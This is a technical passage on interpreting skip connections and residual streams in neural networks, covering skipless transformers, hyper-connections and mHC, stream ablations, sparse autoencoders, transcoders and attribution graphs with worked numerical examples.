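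In a trained model, the attention layers' output had a condition number near a million before the skip was added and around a thousand afterwards. The theory is less conclusive, because it covers a simplified form of attention without softmax and gives only an upper limit on the condition number, which allows poor conditioning but does not prove it occurs. Ji and colleagues also assume, without proof, that the conditioning of a block's output is a good proxy for that of its Jacobian.

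A skipless transformer can nevertheless train well with the right starting weights. Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Skip*, removed every attention and feed-forward skip from a vision transformer and changed how they initialised the attention layers:

1. They chose the value and output matrices so that their product initially stretches every direction equally.
2. They set the product of the query and key matrices to a random matrix plus a multiple of the identity, which encourages each token to attend mostly to itself.

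They trained the models on ImageNet with AdamW and with SOAP, an optimiser that also uses information about the curvature of the loss:

| Model | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| With skips | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Without skips, usual initialisation | 61.4% | 77.0% |
| Without skips, new initialisation | 78.1% | 80.8% |

So attention depends on its skip partly because of the training recipe. SOAP alone recovered most of the lost accuracy. The final half-point lead over the model with skips is too small to mean much, since there is only one figure per setting. The table also lacks a model with both skips and the new attention initialisation, even though the earlier work that initialisation comes from found that it improved ordinary transformers.

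The new initialisation also partly replaces the skip connection. When a token attends mostly to itself, its own state passes through the attention layer much as it would have passed through the skip, though the value and output matrices may rotate it. The experiment shows that a vision transformer can train without a separate skip, but not that it can do without an early route for each token's own signal.

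These experiments covered only vision models. For language, *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) matched the training loss of standard transformers using modified attention, but its skipless models had to train for about five times as long. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) makes training stable by changing the attention matrix, but its method does not suit models that process text only from left to right.

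### What a retrained network says about the original

Even when a skipless network performs equally well, it may represent its inputs differently. In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji and colleagues also trained smaller models without labels and used their features to locate the main object in an image. On one dataset, the model scored 53.5 without skips and 32.3 with them. When they used features from a single layer to label the regions of complex scenes, the skipless model did slightly worse (22.5 against 23.7), but combining several layers closed the gap. Ji and colleagues suggest that skips already mix information from several depths into each layer. If so, a layer in the skipless model is a poor guide to what the same-numbered layer does in the original.

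*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) found that transformers with skip connections develop heavy-tailed activations, with a few extremely large values, while those without can keep a distribution close to a bell curve. PCA results could therefore differ considerably between two networks that perform about equally well.

Retraining is a good way to test claims about what an architecture tends to produce, such as these large values. Raghu and colleagues used it to test how skips affect the similarity between layers. The comparison is cleanest when both versions use the same initialisation and optimiser, although settings that suit one version may make the other train less well.

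A difference in loss after retraining does not measure what a skip connection contributes to the original network, because that contribution cannot depend on how well a different network happened to train. Babariya's 10M models differed in loss by 1.77 depending on which kind of skip they kept. In the failed reproduction, the attention-skip models' losses ranged from 2.130 to 3.354, so the difference could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.2.

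Even a perfect match between the retrained and original networks would not show what the skip connection contributed to the original's output. For an input of 2, the one-unit block $x - 0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ gets 2 from its skip and −1.8 from its branch. Its two-unit replacement without a skip, $0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, gets 0.2 from one hidden unit and nothing from the other. The outputs agree for every input, but only the first network cancels a large direct signal. An analyst has to measure the skip and the branch in the original network to find that cancellation.

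## Measuring skips whose weights are learned

An ordinary additive skip passes its signal on unchanged. Some networks instead learn a weight for each earlier signal. How much a skip contributes depends on the size of its signal as well as its weight, so the weight alone is not a reliable measure of the skip's importance. For example, a skip with a weight of 0.9 on a signal of size 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.2 on a signal of size 2 contributes 0.4.

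The weight can also change without affecting the network's behaviour. If the layer that produces the first signal made it ten times smaller and the skip's weight rose from 0.9 to 9, the contribution would still be 0.09. A skip whose weight is exactly zero contributes nothing, but the same signal may still arrive by another route.

Some networks compute new weights for every token. For these networks, the analyst has to multiply weight by signal for each token before averaging. Suppose the weight is 1 when the signal is 2, and 0 when the signal is 0, and both cases are equally common. The average contribution is 1, but multiplying the average weight by the average signal gives 0.5.

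### Concatenated skips

DenseNet, an image classifier from 2017, lays the outputs of earlier layers side by side as the input to the next one. The receiving layer has separate weights for each source, so its total input splits exactly:

$$z = \sum_j W_j x_j + b$$

Here $x_j$ is the signal from source $j$, after any normalisation or ReLU that comes before the weights. Plotting the average absolute weight in each $W_j$ can mislead an analyst about which layers matter, because the average ignores both the size of $x_j$ and the way positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, weights of 1 and −1 on a signal of (5, 5) give a contribution of zero, although both the weights and the signal are large.

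U-Nets, which many image generators use, have long skips. An encoder shrinks the image in stages, a decoder enlarges it again, and a skip connects each encoder stage to the decoder stage of the same resolution, usually by concatenation. The decoder therefore receives both the skipped features and the "backbone" features, which come through the lower resolutions.

One test is to rescale the skipped features relative to the backbone features. Suppose the skipped features contribute 3 to a decoder unit and the backbone features contribute 4. Halving the skipped features lowers the total from 7 to 5.5. The analyst could have predicted this from the contributions, but the experiment also shows how the rest of the decoder responds.

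Normalisation can make the result of rescaling features ambiguous. If it rescales both sets of features together, halving the skipped features has the same effect as doubling the backbone features, because only their ratio matters. A better image after strengthening the backbone could therefore mean that the skip had been too strong. If the skipped features have their own normalisation, rescaling them beforehand doesn't change the output, even if the decoder depends on them.

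### Weighted sums over earlier blocks

Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *DenseFormer*, add a weighted sum after every transformer block:

$$Y_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} \alpha_{i,j} X_j$$

$X_0$ is the embedding, $X_j$ is the output of block $j$, and $Y_i$ is the input to the next block. Training starts with a weight of 1 on the latest block's output and 0 on the others, so the model begins as an ordinary transformer. A model with 48 blocks has only 1,224 of these weights, so they are easy to plot. Pagliardini and colleagues found a pattern in the learned weights that was stable across random seeds, and took it as evidence that the model reuses signals from distant layers.

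The weights are hard to interpret on their own because each block keeps its internal skips, so its output already contains earlier signals. If the first block's branches add $b_1$, then $X_1 = X_0 + b_1$. With weights of −0.5 on $X_0$ and 1 on $X_1$, the next block receives

$$-0.5X_0 + (X_0 + b_1) = 0.5X_0 + b_1$$

The negative weight reduces the embedding's contribution but does not reverse it. If the weight were zero, the embedding would arrive at full strength. To find the embedding's net weight, the analyst has to expand the sum until its only terms are the embedding and the outputs of individual branches.

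Training comparisons give separate evidence that access to earlier blocks helps. A 48-block DenseFormer reached a perplexity of 17.84, compared with 17.94 for an ordinary 64-block transformer that ran at the same speed. Adding a learned scale to each ordinary skip did not help significantly, so better scaling alone probably does not explain the gain. These comparisons evaluate the architecture and do not measure how much any one skip contributes in a trained model.

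Pagliardini and colleagues contrast their fixed weights with an earlier design, depth-wise attention, which uses dot products to compute each token's weights over the blocks. The averages of these weights have the same limitation as those of the token-dependent skip above.

### Several residual streams

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single residual stream with several parallel ones, which start as copies of the embedding. If $X_l$ is a table with one row per stream, each attention or MLP layer computes

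$$X_{l+1} = H_l^{\mathrm{res}}X_l + (H_l^{\mathrm{post}})^{\top} f_l\big(H_l^{\mathrm{pre}}X_l\big)$$

The three learned matrices have different roles:

- **Reading:** $H^{\mathrm{pre}}$ has one weight per stream and combines the streams into a single input for the branch.
- **Writing:** $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ has one weight per stream and sets how much of the branch output each stream receives.
- **Mixing:** $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ has a weight for every pair of streams and sets how much of each one passes into each of the others, or stays where it is.

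This is the ordinary residual update when there is one stream and every weight equals 1. In the dynamic version, each weight has a fixed part and a part that depends on the token. Each branch adds a multiple of the same vector to every stream, which *Depth Memory* (2026) describes as a rank-one update. The streams therefore differ only in how they weight the embedding and the branch outputs.

The mixing matrices multiply together over many layers, which can make signals explode. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that the combined matrices in a 27-billion-parameter model could amplify a signal nearly 3,000-fold. Its manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) require every mixing weight to be non-negative and every row and column of the matrix to sum to 1. The model enforces this approximately by rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 20 times, which reduced the maximum amplification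 to about 1.6. The reading and writing weights must also be non-negative.

Here is one update with two streams of one unit each, which hold 4 and 2:

| Step | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.5 and 0.25 | Branch input: 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Mix | 0.9 from the same stream, 0.1 from the other | Streams: 3.8 and 2.2 |
| Write a branch output of 2 | 1 and 0.5 | Added: 2 and 1 |
| New state | | 5.8 and 3.2 |

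Mixing moved some of the signal between streams but left their total at 6. This always happens when the columns of the mixing matrix sum to 1, and it simplifies the direct path. If the model adds up its $n$ streams before the final normalisation, as Zhu and colleagues' models do, the sum is

$$n x_0 + \sum_l s_l\,b_l$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $b_l$ is a branch output and $s_l$ is the sum of its writing weights. Direct logit attribution can use these terms without tracking the streams separately. The mixing matrices still affect what later branches read, and therefore what those branches add. In practice, the columns sum to 1 only approximately, so an analyst who wants exact terms should use the recorded matrices.

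### Unfolding the weights

Zhu and colleagues combined the three matrices to find the net weight on branch $j$'s output in the input to layer $k$:

$$c_{kj} = H_k^{\mathrm{pre}}\,H_{k-1}^{\mathrm{res}}\cdots H_{j+1}^{\mathrm{res}}\,(H_j^{\mathrm{post}})^{\top}$$

This method is much better than inspecting a single matrix because it includes every route through the streams from one branch to another. In a language model with one billion parameters, most layers relied on a few recent layers and some of the earliest ones. The embedding contributed to the input of most layers but was almost absent from the final state.

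The model apparently removed the embedding by cancelling it. Pairs of streams often held the same earlier output with weights of opposite sign, which cancel when the model sums the streams. For example, if two streams hold an output with weights of +1 and −1, a later layer can use that output by reading only the first stream, but the output disappears from the final sum. An exact mHC model cannot cancel signals this way because all its weights are non-negative, so its branches have to write the opposite signal to remove the embedding from the final state.

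However, $c_{kj}$ is only a weight. Zhu and colleagues saw that layer 11 had a very small weight in the input to layer 12 and suggested that the two could run in parallel, which would be safe only if the small weight also meant a small contribution. They also took the larger weights on MLP outputs as evidence that these outputs had greater magnitudes than attention outputs, but the matrix does not contain the outputs. Multiplying each weight by its recorded output would settle both questions.

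In a version with one stream, layer 17 had no connection to any later layer. This is stronger evidence that the layer was wasted, because a zero weight gives a zero contribution whatever the signal's size.

Comparing trained versions of an architecture can also hide the benefit of a component that depends on other components. Xie and colleagues found that learned mixing alone improved the loss of unconstrained hyper-connections by 0.022, while learning all three matrices improved it by 0.027, and they concluded that mixing mattered most. Their mixing-only version read equally from every stream and wrote equally to every stream. Under those conditions, if the streams start as copies, a mixing matrix whose rows sum to 1 keeps them identical. The same test in an exact mHC model would therefore show no benefit from mixing, even if mixing was valuable once the streams differed.

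### Ablate and Rescue

*Ablate and Rescue* used interventions to compare streams in an mHC language model with 781 million parameters, 36 layers and four streams, numbered 0 to 3. The procedure was:

1. Run text through the intact model and save the streams and the mixing matrices.
2. Set two streams to zero at one layer, keep the saved mixing matrices, and measure the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions.
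3. Restore one of the two streams to its saved value and calculate the recovery, the percentage of the divergence that this removes.

The table gives the average recovery over all layers for each pair of streams:

| Streams set to zero | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.40% | 58.69% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.61% | 74.78% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.14% | 66.45% |
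| 1 and 2 | 58.47% | 81.10% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.56% | 82.42% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.80% | 71.51% |

Streams 1 and 3 had similar activations under CKA, but they were not interchangeable. After both were zeroed, restoring stream 3 recovered 82.42 per cent of the divergence, while restoring stream 1 recovered only 66.56 per cent. A difference in the size of their activations could be part of the reason, since CKA ignores overall scale.

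Restoring one stream leaves only the other missing, so this test compares removing one stream with removing both. Removing only stream 1 caused 17.58 per cent of the joint damage, and removing only stream 3 caused 33.44 per cent. The model therefore depended more on stream 3 when the other stream was available.

The paper interprets the high recovery in both directions for streams 0 and 2 as redundancy, which may be correct, but high recovery can also occur without redundancy. Suppose the intact model gives two tokens equal probability, and removing either stream shifts their logit difference by 2 in the same direction. Removing both shifts it by 4, so each stream contributes separately. The KL divergence is 0.43 with one stream missing and 1.33 with both missing, so restoring either stream recovers 67 per cent. With very small shifts, the figure would be 75 per cent, close to the 74.78 and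 80.61 per cent for streams 0 and 2. Measuring changes in logits as well would help distinguish redundancy from this effect.

A second experiment replaced one stream at one layer with its state from a prompt that differed by one word. Streams 0 and 2 affected the output more than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2 still affected it well into the middle layers.

Freezing the mixing matrices isolates the signals that the streams carry, but it leaves out part of the streams' normal effect. In an mHC model, the streams also determine the mixing weights for each token, so removing one would ordinarily change how the model routes the others. The results may also depend on using zero as the replacement value, so the test is worth repeating with each stream's mean.

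All these results come from one model, trained on about 3.18 billion tokens, or roughly four per parameter. It had learned so few facts that only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed a knowledge check, which is why the second experiment measured changes in the whole output distribution. The streams might work differently in a model with more training.

### Dominant streams in small models

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) point out in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* that renumbering the streams and rearranging their weights to match doesn't change the network's function. Stream 2 in one model therefore need not correspond to stream 2 in another.

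Alimaskina and colleagues trained models using variants of mHC, at sizes of about 120 million and 360 million parameters. In their main analysis of the smaller size, one stream supplied most of the branches' input and received most of their output. It also grew much larger than the others in the deeper layers. They suggest that this dominance reinforces itself, since a larger stream contributes more to each branch even at the same reading weight. For example, a stream with 70 per cent of the reading weight and three times the size of the others would supply about 88 per cent of a branch's input, measured by size.

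They also trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that reconstruct all four streams from one shared set of features. They assigned each feature to the stream where it had the largest output weights. From layer 4 onward, most features belonged to the dominant stream. This evidence is weaker than it appears because reconstructing a larger stream generally takes larger output weights, so the assignment may partly reflect the streams' difference in size.

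After the earliest layers, the mixing matrices were often close to the identity, which carries each stream forward separately. Alimaskina and colleagues trained new models with the matrices fixed at the identity except in every sixth layer. On held-out web text, perplexity went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the larger one. They concluded that the restriction mostly preserved performance. But on C4, another collection of web text, the larger model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15, so the mixing may have mattered more for some text.

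Starting the streams with slightly different learned scales made their sizes more even and generally improved perplexity. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) separates the streams' roles more deliberately by training different streams on different objectives. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) found only limited evidence of a dominant stream when it used mHC to adapt an existing model.

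### Streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash

mHC is also in use at a much larger scale, in the *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) series. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams. To measure how widely each layer spread its reading or writing, they converted the weights to shares $p_j$ and calculated an effective number of streams:

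$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

Equal shares give 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, but no single stream dominated throughout. Streams 0 and 1 usually had the largest reading weights in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 in the second half.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the weights without retraining. When they kept only the largest reading or writing weights for each token, they rescaled those weights to preserve their total. The last column gives the change in the average score on six benchmarks:

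| Change | Increase in perplexity | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the three largest reading weights | 2.4% | −0.38 |
| Keep the three largest writing weights | 2.7% | −0.05 |
| Keep the two largest reading weights | 12.1% | −2.92 |
| Keep the two largest writing weights | 14.0% | −6.59 |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% | +0.04 |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41.4% | Not reported |
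| Average mixing for every token in layers 0–21 | 0.2% | −0.25 |

Two streams per layer were not enough for every task, even though the effective number was about two. Keeping only the two largest writing weights cut accuracy on the maths problems in GSM8K from 95.75 to 58.15 per cent, while the score on MMLU barely changed. The smaller weights evidently carried something needed for the maths problems.

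The mixing weights are similarly misleading. Judging by Zhao and colleagues' measurements, in layers 0–21 other streams supplied on average only about 9 per cent of the weight in each stream's update, but removing this exchange raised perplexity by 41.4 per cent. In the later layers the share was about 2 per cent, and removing the exchange did little damage.

Replacing the early mixing matrices with their averages, instead of the identity, had almost no effect. The model depended on the exchange between streams but hardly on adjusting it for each token. Showing this required both replacements, because the identity removes the exchange entirely, while the average removes only its variation across tokens.

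## Tracing direct effects between learned features

A contribution is easiest to interpret when the component that sends it represents one concept, but a neuron in a language model may respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. If such a neuron contributes 1.5 to an output, we can't tell from that number which concept mattered.

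Researchers train a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of learned features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects a pattern, and a decoder vector, which is multiplied by the feature's activation and added to the reconstruction. There are far more features than units, but only a few are active at once, and many of those correspond to something recognisable, such as the names of US states.

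Three versions differ in what they read and what they reconstruct:

| Network | Reads | Reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place | The same activations |
| Transcoder | An MLP layer's input | That layer's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | All MLP outputs, with each feature writing to its own layer's output and later ones |

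*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers. With autoencoders, the effect of one feature on a later one has to pass through an MLP's neurons, whose nonlinearity makes the effect depend on everything else in the input. A transcoder replaces the whole layer, so simple linear connections can start and end at its features.

### Computed here or carried here

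Like PCA, a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream doesn't separate what a layer wrote from what the skip connection carried. If a feature has an activation of 5, the layer may have written all 5, the skip may have carried all 5 from earlier, or the skip may have carried 8 and the layer removed 3.

Checking whether the feature was active before the layer helps, but not always. If the feature switches on when its signal reaches 4, and the layer raises that signal from 3.9 to 4.1, the feature seems to appear at that layer even though the skip connection carried nearly all of the signal.

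Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, cite evidence that autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar features, while those trained on neighbouring MLP outputs learn separate sets. A running sum would produce this pattern, because each layer of the stream carries forward what earlier layers added. A transcoder avoids much of the duplication because it reconstructs only what the MLP adds, so it has no need to represent a signal that just passes along the skip connection.

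### Following a feature through the layers

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, which used a single autoencoder for all layers, also examined whether features stay active from layer to layer. The researchers expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones. Individual features were active at many layers when measured over many tokens, but often at only one layer for a single token.

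This doesn't show that the model erased them. The autoencoder standardised each state and kept only its strongest features, 32 by default. A signal that the skip carried unchanged could drop out of the top 32 once later layers wrote larger ones.

A crosscoder reads several layers, gives each feature a single activation, and reconstructs all the layers from these activations. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of the residual stream in each of four language models. A typical feature's decoder vectors had similar lengths at all eight layers, which suggested that the feature spanned them all. They then hid one layer at a time from the crosscoder and measured how much the feature's activation changed. They divided the sum of these changes by the largest one, so changes of 4, 2, 1 and 1 would give 8/4 = 2. The average was about 2 out of a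 possible 8, whereas the same calculation on decoder lengths gave more than 7.

Demou and colleagues call this a failure to learn features that span layers. Their version ties weights across layers and randomly hides layers during training, which roughly doubled the measure and cut reconstruction error by 25 to 50 per cent. However, if a skip connection carries a signal unchanged through eight layers, a crosscoder can read one copy and reconstruct the rest. A low score therefore shows where the crosscoder reads the feature, not how many layers of the model contain it.

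Feature-flow analysis starts with a separate autoencoder for each layer and matches features with similar directions across layers. A match suggests that a feature persisted, but the skip connection could have carried it or a layer could have rewritten it.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared the sets of features that contributed to a concept at successive layers. Starting somewhere between layers 8 and 12, the sets for adjacent layers overlapped by about 0.9 (shared features divided by all features in either set). The paper concludes that later layers refine a core formed early on. That may be right, but the skip connection alone would produce much of the overlap, since each layer's state contains the previous one.

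### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one another, and to the output, on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the following procedure at the AI company Anthropic:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to reconstruct the output of every MLP layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, and is active only if the result exceeds a threshold.
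2. Run the prompt through the original model. Replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error term, which supplies whatever the reconstruction missed.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values from the original run. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
4. Compute an edge from every token embedding, active feature and error term to every later active feature and to the likely outputs.
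5. Prune the graph. Take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and score nodes by their total influence on the output over all paths. Remove the least influential nodes and edges.
6. Change the activations of chosen features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

The edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is

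$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\,J_{\ell\to t}\,e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_{s,\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The sum covers the layers to which the source writes before the target reads the stream. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ carries a signal through the skips and frozen attention heads but not through any MLP.

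This has the same form as Sanger's 1989 contribution, apart from the target's sign, but the weight is now a product of several learned parts, and the sender and receiver can be many layers apart. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, the edges are called direct effects because no other feature lies between the sender and receiver. The signal may still have passed through attention heads, so an edge can include more than the direct path along the skip connections.

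### Two edges into one feature

Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "basketball" feature at the last token reads only the first of two units in the stream. A "sport" feature at the same token has activation 2 and decoder vector (0.5, 1). Its signal reaches the "basketball" feature along the skip connection with a weight of 0.5, the first entry of the decoder vector.

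A "Michael Jordan" feature at an earlier token has an activation of 4 and the decoder vector (0, 1). An attention head's matrix turns this vector into (1.5, 0), and the head gives the earlier token an attention weight of 0.5.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sport", along the skip | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Michael Jordan", through the head | 4 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 3 |
| Input to "basketball" | | | 4 |

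With a normalisation scale of 1 and no other inputs, the two edges account for the whole signal that reaches the "basketball" feature.

The skip-only weight of 0.5 is the same for every prompt, apart from normalisation, so an analyst could calculate such weights for all pairs of features without running the model on any text. But many of the largest weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by weighting each connection by how often its two features were active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the corrected values can differ greatly from the original weights and depend on the dataset.

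### What freezing leaves unexplained

The example does not explain why the head's attention weight on "Jordan" was 0.5. Suppose the "sport" feature had raised it from 0.1. Removing "sport" would then lower the "Michael Jordan" edge from 3 to 0.6 and eliminate the "sport" edge of 1. The target's input would fall by 3.4, although the graph attributes only 1 to "sport".

In some cases, this omits the main part of the computation. The path expansion had this gap for induction heads, and Ameisen and colleagues' graphs have it too. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Aunt" with "Sally", copied from earlier in the text, the graph showed what the model had copied but not how the model had found it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

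The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the output. For example, one circuit in the same model suppresses "can't answer" features when the question is about a familiar person, which helps explain why the model answers.

### Testing the edges

Intervening on a source feature is a weak test of its direct edges because, with attention frozen, the effect on the next feature follows almost automatically from the decoder and encoder vectors used to calculate the edge. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard effects further downstream as the real test. If the graph shows that feature A activates feature B and B activates feature C, suppressing A should also change C.

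In the case studies, changing features mostly had the predicted effects. For the sum 36 + 59, researchers reversed the activations of features for numbers ending in 6. The features for sums ending in 5 weakened, those for the approximate size of the sum largely did not, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The final digit looked as if the model had added 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9. But when researchers reversed the features for the final 9 instead, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected if it had added 6 + 6.

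Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. This is good evidence that the graphs identify important connections. The case studies were less demanding tests than they may appear, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

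Longer chains are less reliable. The researchers perturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew much larger over later layers. The researchers suspect that freezing the normalisation scale is one reason the sizes of the changes diverged so much.

### Shortcuts that the model may not use

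A cross-layer transcoder has its own skip connections, because a feature can write directly to the outputs of later MLPs. This shortens the paths in its graphs. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 edges long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The separate transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1.

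The shorter graph is convenient if later layers only amplify "Copenhagen". A model may need to do this because the residual stream grows with depth, so an unchanged signal becomes small by comparison. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other in the longer graph. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves out a real step.

The training penalty can encourage such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of all of a feature's decoder vectors. Suppose two features, each with an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1, write to two different layers. As long as the penalty is roughly proportional to length, their total penalty is 2. One feature that writes both vectors has a penalty of only $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}$, or about 1.41. If the original model computes B from A and then C from B, the transcoder can reduce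 the penalty by writing both B and C from A. The graph would then show a direct edge from A to C that the model does not have.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this in a small Boolean network whose true circuit was known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers. In real language models, the paper found that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. This is weaker evidence because the true circuit is unknown, so either explanation could be wrong.

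### Skip transcoders

Paulo and colleagues added a different kind of bypass, which runs from a transcoder's input to its output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x+b_1) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

TopK keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ starts at zero and learns the part of the MLP that a linear map can approximate, so the features can represent the rest.

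To measure reconstruction, the researchers substituted each network's output for the MLP's and recorded the increase in the language model's prediction loss. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe about 500 features and then judge whether highlighted words in new examples fitted each description. The table gives the accuracy of those judgements, known as the fuzzing score:

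| Model, active features | Loss increase: autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Fuzzing: autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% | 78.4% | – | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% | 77.2% | – | 85.7% |
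| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% | 80.5% | – | 84.6% |

Skip transcoders did better than autoencoders on both measures in every model. Only the Pythia-160M rows isolate the effect of the bypass, and there it mainly improved reconstruction. Most of the gain in interpretability was present without it. The ordinary transcoder's loss unexpectedly rose when it could use more features, so individual training runs may be noisy.

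The scores are limited because they cover only the features, not the bypass. Suppose an MLP computes $3x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, and the bypass learns the $3x$ term. For an input of 2, the bypass contributes 6 and a feature contributes 1, so a perfect description of that feature would explain one seventh of the output.

The bypass is a linear map, so its output can be traced exactly to earlier features. If the bypass multiplies its input by 3, and one earlier feature supplied 1.5 of that input and another supplied 0.5, it passes on 4.5 from the first and 1.5 from the second. An attribution graph can include these amounts in its edges without an error term. The bypass also applies the same map to every input, so it cannot contain a rule that treats some inputs differently.

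This answers the part of the objection about dividing the credit, but it does not explain what the map does. In Pythia-160M, $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ has 589,824 weights, and nothing in training makes them sparse or easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues suggest singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that a matrix stretches most, but they leave that analysis to future work. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), which uses the same design, also leaves it to future work. Paulo and colleagues expect skip transcoders to be better for tracing circuits but did not test this. A study that uses a skip transcoder should at least report how much of each MLP's output comes through the bypass.

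Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ makes the transcoder predict the full residual stream after the MLP. For measuring direct paths, it is better to keep the two matrices separate, because the identity matrix represents the model's own skip connection and $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ represents part of what the MLP computes.

### Error terms and completeness scores

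An attribution graph's error terms make up for everything the transcoder misses, so the graph reproduces the original model's output exactly. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model without error terms or freezing, its top prediction matched the original's on only 50 per cent of prompts. They excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident.

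Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues examined a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes.

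For example, suppose an output receives 80 per cent of its input from one feature and 20 per cent from an error. The feature receives 75 per cent of its input from a token and 25 per cent from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.78.

On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while the graph from separate transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. The completeness scores are close, but the lower replacement score means that far less of the influence in the separate-transcoder graph can be traced back to the prompt. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

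Such scores apply to the full graph, not necessarily to the small part a researcher explains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier circuits built from autoencoder features, where the part the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

A small error can also mean that a layer does little computation. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders for an image generator and found lower errors for the layers that process the text prompt than for those that process the image. The paper explains that the text layers are easier to imitate because they mostly pass the prompt's features through.

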